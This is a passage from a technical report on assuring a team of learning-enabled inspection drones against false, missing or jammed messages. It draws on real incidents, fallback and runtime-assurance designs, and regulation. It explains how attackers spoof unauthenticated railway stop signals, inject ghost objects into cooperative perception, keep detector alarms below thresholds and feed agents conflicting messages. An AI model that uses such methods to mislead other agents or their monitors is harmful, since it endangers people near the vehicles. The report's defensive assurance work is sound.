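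CBS News reported a competing explanation, that mobile phone service had failed and the cars had lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing attributes the stops to a flood of requests, which requires at least some working connections. Both could have happened in different places. The filing is the better source for the main cause because it gives times and was written to answer a regulator's questions, though it is still the company's own account. Philip Koopman, an outside expert on the safety of driverless cars, came to a similar view. He told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

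Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This reduces the load on the assistants, but the marker is also a message, and if somebody set it by mistake, every car in the region would check less often than it should. Waymo also told the city that it had trained more hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

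The changes did not end the city's complaints. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, the mayor wrote that the manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). More than 100,000 people had come for the fireworks, so the causes may have been quite different from those in December. In November, the company agreed to pause its service before a storm (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). A pause like this limits the conditions in which the cars operate instead of relying on the cars to handle the storm.

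### False stop signals on Polish railways

On the evening of 25 August 2023, somebody transmitted false emergency signals near Szczecin in north-western Poland, stopping about twenty trains. The signal, called Radio-Stop, is a fixed sequence of three audio tones on an ordinary analogue radio channel. Locomotives carry equipment, with no trained components, that applies the emergency brakes when it detects the tones.

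The system has no authentication, so the locomotive reacts to the tones whoever sends them. An attacker needs only a suitable transmitter and the sequence, which was publicly known. Press reports said the intruders also broadcast the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Trains near Szczecin were running again within hours, but false signals stopped more trains elsewhere in the country over the next two days. Police arrested two Polish men in the eastern city of Białystok. The railway said passengers had not been in danger.

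The main public sources for this case are press reports and short official statements, so the numbers are less certain than those from San Francisco. The weakness is easier to establish because it follows from how the signal works.

The advantage of an open stop signal is that a railway worker who sees a broken rail can stop every train in range without waiting for permission. If receivers accepted only signals with a valid key, an expired key could block a real warning. Poland had already planned to move its railways to GSM-R, a digital radio network that checks the identity of the devices that join it. But replacing radios across a country takes years, and until then trains that depend on the old signal have to keep stopping for it.

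### Different failures need different tests

| | Reagan National | San Francisco | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with the messages | Interference produced false alerts | Genuine requests exceeded the capacity to answer | Outsiders sent false commands |
| Response | Pilots manoeuvred or broke off landings | Cars waited where they were | Trains braked |
| Trained part | None | Driving software | None |
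| Reported scale | At least a dozen flights | 1,593 stops among 829 cars | About twenty trains on the first evening |
| Would checking the sender have prevented it? | Unknown, because the mechanism is not public | No | Yes, if receivers rejected unsigned commands |

The San Francisco case is the hardest to address with the kind of evidence the drone developer has gathered so far, because the system could fail without any false requests. The number of wrong messages $C$ could have been zero, so a certificate for up to two wrong messages would have held while the cars blocked the streets. The developer needs a separate claim about load, supported by a test in which all ten drones ask the ground station for help at once.

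The other two cases are reasons to test false messages that reach many receivers at once. At Reagan National, a common-cause error affected at least a dozen flights. The developer can reproduce the effect, if not the mechanism, by showing every drone an obstacle that does not exist. For the Polish case, testers can record a genuine stop command, replay it from a transmitter outside the site, and check that the drones reject the replay and still obey the genuine command.

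All three responses were meant to be safe, and each usually is for a single vehicle. Waiting at a dark traffic light is safer than guessing when to go, but a waiting car can do harm if it blocks an ambulance. An attacker can also trigger such a response on purpose, as happened in Poland.

### What incident records leave out

Most records of such incidents were made for other purposes. The SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It compiled the count from public calls and staff reports, and says the count is much lower than the true number because staff put their core duties before documentation. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records showed at least four such incidents.

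Summaries can introduce further errors. According to the SFCTA's account of the hearing, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure was 1,593 stops, and only 829 cars were in the area, so some cars were evidently counted more than once. Waymo at first treated even the number of stops as confidential, and the city still has no access to the location and duration of each stop.

Near misses are more common than accidents and often go unnoticed even when they are recorded. In the three years before the January 2025 collision near Reagan National that killed 67 people, there were 85 close calls around the airport. The FAA had reviewed the data and missed the trend (Funk, 2025, *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts*). The count depends heavily on the definition. AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts* cites 15,214 occasions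 over a similar period when airliners and helicopters near the airport came closer than they should have, about 180 times as many.

Missing messages are particularly easy to overlook because no alarm sounds when a message that nobody expects fails to arrive. The helicopter in that collision had not broadcast its location for 730 days, and investigators then found eight more in the same unit that had not done so since 2023. In August 2026, controllers at the same airport did not hear the warning calls before the president's helicopter took off, and an attempt to relay the warning through another facility also failed, according to CBS News' *Marine One's warning calls before mishap went unheard*. The helicopter and an airliner came within about 0.8 miles and 700 feet of each other. The case became public because of who was using the helicopter. A similar loss of radio contact between two delivery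 drones might never become public.

Records also seldom include exposure, the number of flights, trips or messages that took place without trouble. Without it, nobody can tell whether ten incidents a year are many or few. Even a known exposure can mislead when one cause affects everything at once. Suppose the ten inspection drones each make five flights a day for 20 days without an incident. If the flights were independent, the developer could be 95% confident after these 1,000 flights that fewer than about three in 1,000 go wrong. But satellite interference across the site would affect every flight that day, so for this threat the developer has only 20 observations, which are compatible with interference on as many as one day in seven.

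## Fallback behaviour when messages cannot be trusted

The drone developer's third claim is that the fallback is safe once messages are worse than the stated limits. For that to be true, a drone has to switch in time and then fly safely with less information. A fallback can also cause harm while working as its designers intended, as happened when the taxis waited in San Francisco and the trains braked in Poland.

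### Five levels of fallback

An agent that distrusts some of its messages does not have to stop at once. It has five possible responses, which it can combine.

| Response | Trigger | What it needs | Its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore one sender | One sender's reports conflict with the agent's own sensors or with several other senders | A way to tell which sender is wrong | The agent may lose the only report of a hidden obstacle |
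| Rely on own sensors | Too few usable messages, or no way to tell which are wrong | A policy trained without messages | The agent cannot detect anything out of its own view |
| Slow down or widen spacing | The agent's view or following distance is too short for its speed | Time, and room behind | Others may run into it, and the change takes a while |
| Stop, hover or land | The agent's own sensors fail, or the way ahead is unsafe | A place that is safe to occupy | It may block others or stop somewhere dangerous |
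| Hand over to a person | The situation is one that the rules do not cover | A working link and a free operator | The agent has to stay safe until the operator is ready |

An agent has to know which sender is wrong before it can ignore that sender. In the 2023 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a car trusted its own map of free space, so it could identify any sender whose map contradicted its own. If two other cars disagree about a place the receiver cannot see, the receiver has to rely on a majority, which may not be honest. Asking other cars for their verdict also fails if the attacker sends the false data only to one car, because the others have received nothing suspicious.

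An agent's own sensors are better at exposing false objects than at revealing missed ones. Using only the victim's own map, the detector in the same study flagged 70% to 78% of false objects and 24% to 29% of missed ones. When it also used maps from the other cars, it flagged 80% to 85% of false objects and 38% to 43% of missed ones. These rates include ordinary perception errors as well as attacks. In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues say that discarding other cars' data without losing sight of hidden objects is an open problem.

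Handing control to a person takes time. If an operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation, a drone flying at ten metres a second will cover 100 metres, so it should already be hovering somewhere safe when it alerts the operator. Jamming may also block the operator's link.

### Why the fallback needs its own policy

A policy trained with messages may have no sensible input when those messages are missing. The Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) policy of Sun and colleagues takes exactly $k$ messages, where $k$ is at least 1. With $k=2$, a drone that receives only one message cannot run the policy. A programmer could replace the missing message with zeros, but the policy may treat them as a neighbour at the corner of the map.

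The certificate fails well before that point. If $M$ messages arrive and $C$ of them are false, the median condition for $k=2$ becomes

$$(M-C)(M-C-1) > \tfrac{1}{2}M(M-1).$$

With two false messages, this holds when eight or nine messages arrive but not when seven do. A drone that loses contact with two honest neighbours behind a tank therefore loses its guarantee, even though it still receives seven messages. Wrongly ignoring honest neighbours has the same effect, so a drone keeps the guarantee if it ignores one by mistake but loses it if it ignores two.

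The policy's memory may also contain false messages from the seconds before the switch, and these can go on influencing the drone after it has stopped using new messages. A fallback policy should therefore keep its own history, recorded from the drone's sensors from take-off onwards.

The fallback policy also has to handle situations it would not have entered by itself. A policy that learns to fly alone will approach a narrow gap slowly, but it may have to take over just after the main policy has entered the gap at full speed because three neighbours reported it clear. Training and tests should start from such moments, which the developer can take from recorded flights of the main policy.

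The non-communicating baseline is a natural candidate for the fallback policy, since some attacked agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments did worse than it did. A good average reward is not a safety argument, though. To stay five metres from a stationary obstacle, a drone that relies on its own range finder needs a clear view of at least

$$d = 5 + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

metres, where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before it brakes and $a$ its deceleration. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs 16 metres at ten metres a second. Where a tank blocks the view beyond eight metres, the highest safe speed is five metres a second. Relying on its own sensors will therefore often require the drone to slow down as well.

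### A verified controller at the safety boundary

A separately trained fallback policy is as hard to verify as any other trained policy, so runtime assurance backs it up with a simpler, verified mechanism. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did this without determining why the pilot had stopped flying, and a drone's monitor can likewise respond to a policy's dangerous command without determining its cause.

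The Simplex design has three parts: an advanced controller (here the trained policy), a verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the baseline controller can be much less capable. For a drone, it might only brake and hover. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the advanced controller, which suits a policy that is often retrained. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller.

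The decision module has to switch while recovery is still possible. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour has not hit it yet but can no longer avoid it. Similarly, a drone 12 metres from a tank and approaching at ten metres a second is still outside the five-metre limit but can no longer stop before crossing it.

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the design to teams. Each agent has its own baseline controller and decision module. For two agents that can both brake at a rate $a$ and are approaching each other at a relative speed $\Delta v$, the distance $d$ between them has to satisfy

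$$d \ge d_{\min} + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{4a}.$$

Two drones flying towards each other at 10 m/s have a relative speed of 20 m/s. If each can brake at $a=5$ m/s² and they must stay at least 5 metres apart, they have to start braking when they are at least 25 metres apart. An agent switches to its baseline controller if the worst possible action in the next time step could take the pair past this braking boundary. It switches back only when several worst-case steps in a row could not take them past it, which prevents it from switching rapidly between controllers.

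In a 50-second simulation of 15 robots forming a flock without the Simplex design, several robots came too close to each other before the flock settled at about 40 seconds. With the Simplex design, no robots came too close, the flock settled at about 18 seconds, and the baseline controllers were in charge for only 2.47% of the time. Each result comes from a single run.

The proof assumes that every agent uses the design and accurately knows its neighbours' positions and speeds. Both assumptions can fail when messages are false. If drone 3 reports that it is 30 metres away when it is 22, drone 7's decision module may not trigger braking. A compromised drone may not brake at all. The drones should therefore calculate the boundary from their own range finders wherever they can, and fly slowly where the range finders' reach is too short.

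*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching conditions that leave the neural controller in charge until shortly before a violation becomes unavoidable. These conditions worked in a simulated electricity grid, even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs. Switching to the fallback this late avoids unnecessary interruptions, but the switch comes too late if the measured distance to a violation is wrong by more than the small remaining margin.

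Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller, so the backup can itself be a neural network. Fallbacks with several levels are harder to prove safe. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), an earlier design gave a drone several levels of fallback without proving that it stays safe and stable under them. The developer therefore has to test both the individual levels and the transitions between them.

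### From cooperative to sensor-only cruise control

Platoons of cars or trucks show how much distance a fallback can cost. With cooperative adaptive cruise control, each vehicle measures the distance to the one ahead by radar and also receives that vehicle's commanded acceleration by radio. If the radio fails, the follower has only ordinary adaptive cruise control. In a well-known design by Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues, the follower adjusts its own commanded acceleration $u$ according to

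$$h\,\dot{u} = -u + k_p e + k_d \dot{e} + u_{\text{ahead}}.$$

Here $e$ is how far the distance exceeds its target, $h$ is the time gap in seconds, $k_p$ and $k_d$ set how strongly the vehicle reacts, and $u_{\text{ahead}}$ is the value received by radio. The target distance is the time gap multiplied by the speed, plus a small fixed distance.

A platoon has to be string stable, meaning that a disturbance shrinks as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Otherwise a touch of the brakes at the front can grow into an emergency stop at the back. If the vehicles carry out commands instantly, the minimum time gap without the radio term follows from the equation:

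$$h \ge \sqrt{2/k_p} \qquad \text{when } k_d^2 \ge 2k_p.$$

With $k_p=0.2$ and $k_d=0.7$, this gives a minimum time gap of 3.2 seconds without the radio term. With the radio term and a delay of 0.15 seconds, the minimum is about 0.7 seconds. At 90 kilometres an hour, a vehicle that stops using the radio term therefore has to increase its following distance from about 17 metres to 79. These values are calculated for one choice of settings. Another sensor-only controller, used in platoon simulations, has a time gap of 1.2 seconds, or 30 metres at the same speed, which is still well above 17 metres.

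The vehicles can't open these gaps at once. In a platoon of ten, each follower needs another 62 metres, so the last vehicle has to drop back about 560 metres relative to the first. If it drives five metres a second slower than the leader, this takes nearly two minutes, during which the vehicles are too close together for the controller they are using. Ploeg and colleagues proposed an intermediate step, in which the follower uses its own sensors to estimate the acceleration of the vehicle ahead and replaces the radio value with this estimate. In their simulations and experiments, this damped disturbances better than ordinary adaptive cruise control.

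The trigger for widening the gap between vehicles should depend on the pattern of lost messages. Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability*, adjust the time gap to the length of bursts of lost packets, whereas earlier fallback strategies kept it fixed. At ten messages a second, a vehicle that loses every tenth message misses a tenth of a second of information at a time. If the same losses come as a one-second outage every ten seconds, it drives 25 metres without an update. Counting lost packets does not help against a false acceleration value that arrives on time.

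### What a 5% false positive rate means

Detectors of false messages also raise false alarms. A detector with a 5% false positive rate that runs ten checks a second will raise one false alarm every two seconds on average, but only if the rate applies to each check.

In the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, the 5% is a share of harmless test cases, not a number of alarms per hour. PoseGuard also scores only the objects that reach its last stage. There are none on an empty road, but there might be several at once in heavy traffic, and perception systems run ten to twenty times a second. The two-second figure therefore applies when a single object reaches the last stage at every check, with ten checks a second, but not to driving in general.

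In their 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues instead calculated false positive rates over whole lidar images from attacked scenes, and treated ordinary perception errors as errors the detector should catch. Most of the "false alarms" concerned real objects whose boxes the perception software had drawn inaccurately, and over 80% were about 60 metres from the nearest honest vehicle. A fallback that responds only to nearby alarms would trigger falsely far less often than the published rate suggests.

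The drone developer has to count false fallbacks per flight hour on real flights without an attack, because neither rate measures how often a fallback would start for no reason.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for several in a row. If each check raises an alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of checks until $r$ consecutive alarms is

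$$\frac{1-p^r}{p^r(1-p)}.$$

The same formula gives the average delay during a real attack if $p$ is the share of false messages that the detector catches. The table assumes a 5% false positive rate, ten checks a second and a drone flying at ten metres a second.

| Alarms in a row | Average time until a false fallback | Metres flown before the switch, if each check catches 80% | If each check catches 50% |
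|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 42 seconds | 2.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 minutes | 4.8 | 14 |
| 4 | 4.7 hours | 7.2 | 30 |
| 5 | 3.9 days | 10.3 | 62 |

The last column is more realistic, because PoseGuard caught about half of the attacks in scenes recorded with real vehicles. In that case, waiting for three alarms would add 14 metres to the 16 the drone needs to stop. Ten drones would still have about 14 false fallbacks between them in a twenty-minute flight, and more if each drone checks its nine neighbours separately.

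Requiring consecutive alarms means that one missed detection discards the alarms before it. Switching after five alarms in the last ten checks gives fewer false fallbacks than switching after three in a row, and a faster response to attack. False fallbacks come roughly once an hour, and a detector that catches half of the false messages triggers the switch after about 12 metres.

These times all assume that false alarms are independent of each other, which is doubtful. A badly calibrated sensor or a wrong clock causes errors that last. Suppose that 5% of checks still raise a false alarm, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Three in a row then occur about every 16 seconds instead of every 14 minutes, and five in a row every 24 seconds instead of every four days. Waiting longer does almost no good, so the developer has to find and remove the cause.

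An attacker can also keep the alarm count low. On recorded traffic, the attack in the 2026 study altered three frames, so a rule that requires four alarms in a row would have been too slow even with a perfect detector. In the driving simulator, the attack altered only every other frame, which a rule based on consecutive alarms would seldom catch. The drones should therefore respond mildly to the first alarm. A drone can immediately stop relying on a suspicious sender's reports of free space, with little downside, and require more alarms before it ignores the sender altogether.

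### Attackers who trigger the fallback on purpose

An attacker who wants to stop the work succeeds when an agent makes a safe stop. In the right-turn scenario that Zhang and colleagues recorded at Mcity, the attacker was too far away to place a ghost directly in the victim's path, so it faked a car moving on a crossing path. The ghost appeared in only 76% of the frames over five seconds, but the victim still stopped, and it would have passed a test that counts only collisions.

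One way to limit such attacks is to ensure that a single sender can cause nothing worse than its own exclusion. For example, a drone that doubts drone 3 should not be able to order the others to ignore drone 3. If the threat model allows two compromised drones, the ground station should require accusations from three different drones before it removes a drone from the trusted list. Otherwise the two compromised drones could get honest ones removed until too few messages remained for the certificate.

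This rule doesn't help against jamming, which requires only a transmitter. The drones therefore have to be able to continue safely on their own sensors, at least until they reach a landing place. If they landed immediately whenever they lost messages, anybody outside the fence with a transmitter could choose where they came down. A drone that landed outside the fence would also give the attacker a valid key.

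### Ten drones falling back at once

A fallback that is safe for one drone may be unsafe for a group of ten. If satellite interference or jamming affects the whole site, all ten may switch to the fallback within the same second, when they cannot coordinate. If each one climbs to 40 metres and flies straight back to the same landing pad, they could collide there.

The developer can prevent this by assigning each drone its own landing place and return height before take-off. With five metres between one height and the next, the ten heights span 45 metres. The drones should measure height by air pressure, which does not depend on satellites.

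Some drones may be in fallback while others are not. The distributed Simplex design by Mehmood and colleagues allows for this by splitting the safety condition for each pair of agents into two halves. The pair is safe if both halves hold, and each agent meets its half with its own controls, so the two don't have to agree on a manoeuvre.

Drones also share operators. If ten drones fall back at once and one operator needs two minutes for each, the tenth waits 18 minutes, nearly the length of a flight. Each drone therefore needs enough battery to reach its landing place without help, and the test should trigger all ten fallbacks together.

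### Trusting a sender again

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the baseline controller in the traditional Simplex design stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. A single false alarm would then end a drone's inspection. Their design returns control to the neural controller when it is safe and retrains that controller during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. Retraining a drone's controller in flight would be risky, because an attacker who caused the switch would also be choosing the training examples.

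Mehmood and colleagues' rule for switching back establishes that the drones are far enough apart again, but not that a sender has become trustworthy, because a compromised drone can send accurate reports for as long as the attacker chooses. Suppose a drone needs half a second to detect a false sender and trusts it again after ten seconds of correct messages. In a twenty-minute flight, the attacker could send about 115 bursts of false messages. If the waiting period doubled after each burst, the attacker could send only about seven.

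The right waiting period also depends on the cause. If messages were missing because a tank blocked the radio, the drone can use them again as soon as they arrive regularly. If satellite interference shifted every position, it can wait until the satellite positions agree with its second source for a minute or so. If a drone sent false data with a valid signature, the others should ignore it for the rest of the flight, and the operator should inspect it and replace its key. The same applies to an uncompromised drone with a faulty sensor, because its reports are just as misleading.

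### Fallback rules for the ten drones

These rules could form the basis of the drones' fallback. The numbers follow from the assumptions above, and the developer would have to replace them with measurements.

| What the drone detects | What it does | When it returns to normal |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm about a sender | Stops relying on that sender's reports of free space | After ten seconds without an alarm, doubling each time |
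| Five alarms about a sender in ten checks | Ignores that sender | After inspection on the ground |
| Fewer than eight usable messages, or three senders in conflict with the rest | Switches to the own-sensor policy and limits its speed to what it can see | After ten seconds with at least eight usable messages and no conflict |
| Satellite position differs from the second source by more than two metres | Stops using satellite positions, its own and its neighbours' | After one minute of agreement |
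| Own range finder shows that it is close to the stopping boundary | Verified controller brakes and hovers | When it is well clear of the boundary |
| Hovering place becomes unsafe, or battery reaches its reserve | Flies at its own return height to its own landing place | After a check by the operator |
| Own range finder fails | Stops, climbs slowly to its return height and calls the operator | After repair |

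The third row closes the gap between a policy that is safe with two wrong messages and a fallback that starts only at five, but only if the drone notices the conflict. Three compromised drones that agree with each other about a place no other drone can see would not trigger it. The drone is then protected only by its own range finder and by moving slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, so the speed limit should apply near blind corners even when all nine messages look normal.

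The fallback in the last row is the weakest. A drone without a range finder cannot check that the air above it is clear, and climbing slowly makes a collision less damaging but does not prevent it. Adding a second range finder would be better than refining the rule.

To test these rules, the developer can trigger each one at the worst points of the route and measure how close the drone comes to a structure between the first false message and the moment it is hovering or has landed. The developer can measure the rate of false fallbacks on separate flights without an attack. If 300 independent flights have no false fallbacks, the developer can be 95% confident that they will occur on fewer than about one flight in 100, but only in weather and radio conditions like those of the test flights.

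## What guidance, standards and law require before deployment

By this point the drone developer has a threat table, a certificate for up to two wrong messages, test results and fallback rules. Regulators and customers may ask for more evidence, or for the same evidence in a different form. The detailed guidance on robot teams is voluntary, while the binding law is general and does not specify how many wrong messages a team must withstand.

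### AERoS, a process for robot swarms

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021, explains how to build a safety argument for a machine-learning component while developing the component. It covers offline supervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, such as photographs with the pedestrians marked.

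*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts AMLAS to swarms, which are teams of robots whose overall behaviour arises from their interactions instead of a central plan. This emergent behaviour can be dangerous even if each robot works properly. For example, every robot may avoid obstacles correctly while the group blocks a doorway. AERoS has six stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | Main outputs |
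|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describes the robots, their surroundings and the hazards | Safety requirements for the whole swarm |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable limits, with and without faults | Limits that an expert has reviewed and a simulator has tested |
| 3. Data | Decides what information the robots may use and how to test them | Data requirements, test environment, measures of success, log of assumptions |
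| 4. Behaviour | Designs or optimises the rules for each robot | Candidate algorithm, development log, first test results |
| 5. Verification | Checks the algorithm against the safety requirements | Verification log |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the algorithm on real robots and tests them in realistic conditions | Log of expected differences from the test environment, test results |

At each stage, the developer also writes the part of the argument that explains why the outputs support the safety claims. The six parts together form the safety case. If the developer finds a problem, they go back to an earlier stage.

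### The cloakroom requirements

Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate AERoS with robots that store and fetch jackets at public events. The robots learn their neighbours' positions over Bluetooth, with a suggested range of five metres. On a day without faults, the swarm must have fewer than one collision at more than 0.5 metres a second. If communication fails completely in 10% of the robots, such collisions must increase by less than 0.1%, and encounters with people by less than 10%.

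Numerical limits like these are more useful than a general demand for robustness, because a swarm can clearly fail to meet them. But the 0.1% limit is too small a difference to test in practice. If collisions happened independently and averaged one a day without faults, detecting a 0.1% increase would take several million days of operation with faults and as many without. Another requirement, which allows at most one such collision on a day with faults, is far less strict.

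The example requirements cover robots that cannot communicate, but not robots that send false messages. Two of them are still relevant to the drones. The first allows fewer than five robots to ask a trained person for help at the same time. This addresses the kind of overload that stopped the taxis in San Francisco, but the developer also has to show that a robot can wait safely until it is allowed to ask.

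The second requirement restricts the swarm to places where people carry devices that report their location to the robots. It is the only safety requirement that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not check in a simulator. It also depends on messages more directly than the others do, since a flat battery in an attendee's device could make that person harder for the robots to detect.

AERoS allows any method of producing the robots' behaviour, but it focuses on emergence and leaves learning to guides such as AMLAS. The drone developer could combine the two, although AMLAS is written for systems that learn from labelled examples, and the drones' policy learns by trial and error. AERoS is also only a proposal, and Abeywickrama and colleagues list a worked example of the whole process as future work.

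### One swarm checked in four ways

The follow-up study tested a small part of the cloakroom task. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, used five robots that searched for three carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one could be in the amber zone around it. The researchers checked these rules with:

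- a simple simulator, in 1,000 trials;
- a detailed simulator that included friction, collisions and realistic noise, in 10 trials;
- a formal model, which counted how many robots were searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding a collision, and which a program could check exhaustively;
- real robots tracked by external cameras, in five trials.

All four showed that the robots broke the fire-exit rule. They disagreed about how often. The table gives average times in the 200-second trials.

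| Situation | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The simple simulator's results were even more optimistic. In the formal model built from its data, a robot was in the red zone in 7% of states, compared with 23% in the model built from the detailed simulator's data. The real robots' 73 seconds are about 37% of a trial.

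The detailed simulator and the robots ran the same control code, so the code does not explain the gap between them. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the gap to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that add up over a trial. Five physical trials are too few to tell how much each contributed, and the cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, once for 22.8 seconds.

The study supports the drone developer using a simulator to find out whether a rule can be broken, but not to estimate how often. A developer who needs a rate should fly some of the simulated scenarios for real and measure how much the results differ. The formal model does not solve this problem, because its probabilities came from the simulators and contain the same errors.

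The violation was unsurprising, since the robots moved at random and could not detect the exit. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon. The robots would then depend on a message to comply with the fire-exit rule, and could block the exit if the beacon were jammed or broken. A map stored in each robot would be a sensible backup.

### Assuring the team as well as each agent

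The cloakroom studies set limits for a whole swarm but include no attacker. In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, a position paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Imani and Lan (2026) argue for a similar approach to teams under attack. They think a team can fail even when every agent in it works normally.

An attacker could send drone 3 a message that drone 7 will wait, and send drone 7 a message that drone 3 will wait, so that both fly into the same gap between two tanks. Each drone acted reasonably on the messages it received, so both could pass a test that examines one drone at a time.

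Imani and Lan therefore want developers to assure "coordination invariants", which are conditions that must stay true for the whole team. For the drones, one invariant could be that no two have permission to use the same gap at the same time. Imani and Lan also expect attackers to strike when agents change plans or hand over tasks, because small inconsistencies do the most damage then.

The paper has no experiments and gives no procedure for finding the invariants or proving that they hold. Evidence about individual agents is also still needed. For example, if drone 7's range finder makes it brake in time, the conflicting messages cause a delay of a few seconds instead of the loss of two drones.

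Imani and Lan also argue that static threat models are inadequate because attackers can learn from a team's defences. An assurance case still needs a fixed threat model, since nobody can test a claim about every future attacker. A reasonable compromise is to give the threat model an expiry date and search for attacks again, using newer methods, before that date.

### What British regulators ask for

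In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Civil Aviation Authority and the Health and Safety Executive, discussed inspection robots at a workshop in Manchester. One example was a drone that looks for fires. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evidence discussed there covered fallback modes as well as normal operation. It also included explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, tests in simulation and on real hardware, and proof that an operator can intervene and that the AI and the safety system are independent.

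The drones' braking controller meets part of the last requirement, because it uses the range finder and ignores messages. But if it runs on the same processor as the policy, a flood of messages could slow both. The developer should give the controller a separate processor or show that a flood cannot delay it.

These expectations are not legal requirements. The answers in the report are also anonymous, so a drone developer cannot tell which ones came from the aviation authority.

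### Robustness under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and its robustness rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many safety-related uses. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or "other systems". This seems to cover a wrong message from another agent. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the Act permits a fallback but does not separately require one.

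High-risk systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protective measures must address inputs designed to make an AI model err, which can include falsified messages. The article does not make clear whether "unauthorised third parties" covers an authorised participant, such as a car owner who makes their own car send false data, though the owner is probably a third party from the victim's point of view.

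Article 15 sets no minimum number of wrong messages that a system must withstand. One developer could call protection against one false message "appropriate" while another insists on four. Technical standards are supposed to supply such detail, but they are late. The delay is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

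Article 15 will not apply directly to the ten drones on either date, because they are aircraft and the Act leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law. When the European Commission writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements into account. The developer's own duties will come from those rules.

The 2026 regulation created a similar arrangement for machinery, which probably includes many warehouse robots. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

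Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent danger *or* whose failure endangers people or property, so developers cannot avoid these rules just by describing message sharing as a way to save time. If a failure in the message-handling policy could send a drone into a crane, the policy appears to meet the second half of the definition.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. A developer who retrains a policy every month should ask the responsible authority before relying on the exemption.

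### The US directive on autonomous weapons

US military policy is more explicit about attackers. It does not apply to inspection drones, but it shows what a stronger requirement could look like. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The previous version used the stricter word "ensure" (Scharre, 2023), but the newer wording is closer to what tests can deliver.

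Under the directive, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits of time and area must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, it must end the engagement. The directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Under an earlier version of the Department of Defense directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The principle that losing messages should never give an agent more freedom is useful for civilian agents too.

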